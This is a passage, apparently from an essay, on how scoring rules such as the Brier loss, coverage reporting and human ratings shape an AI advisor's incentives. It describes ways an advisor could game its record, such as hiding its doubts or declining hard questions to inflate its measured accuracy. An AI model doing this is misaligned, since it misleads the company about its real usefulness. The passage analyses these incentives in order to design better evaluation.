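| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The objection holds for the first rule, which gives an advisor a strong reason to hide its doubts. Scoring by lean gives it no reason to hide or reveal them. The Brier loss penalises it for claiming certainty it doesn't have, so strict scoring can encourage caution if the advisor states its confidence as a number.

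It is harder to stop an advisor from avoiding hard questions. Declining them raises its recorded accuracy even if the human who takes over does worse than the advisor would have. Reporting coverage shows how many questions the advisor declined, but to judge whether declining was wise, the company also needs to know how well the human did on them.

Some caveats don't include a probability that can be scored. For example, an AI might recommend a supplier but tell the company to check the supplier's fire insurance. That warning could prevent a large loss, but a record based on deliveries gives the AI no credit for it. The company could keep the original text and ask purchasing staff to rate a sample of warnings before they know how the suppliers performed. These ratings would be slower and less consistent than a score based on deliveries. But if the company used only the delivery-based score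 to train the AI or decide what to pay for it, it would not reward the AI for mentioning the insurance.
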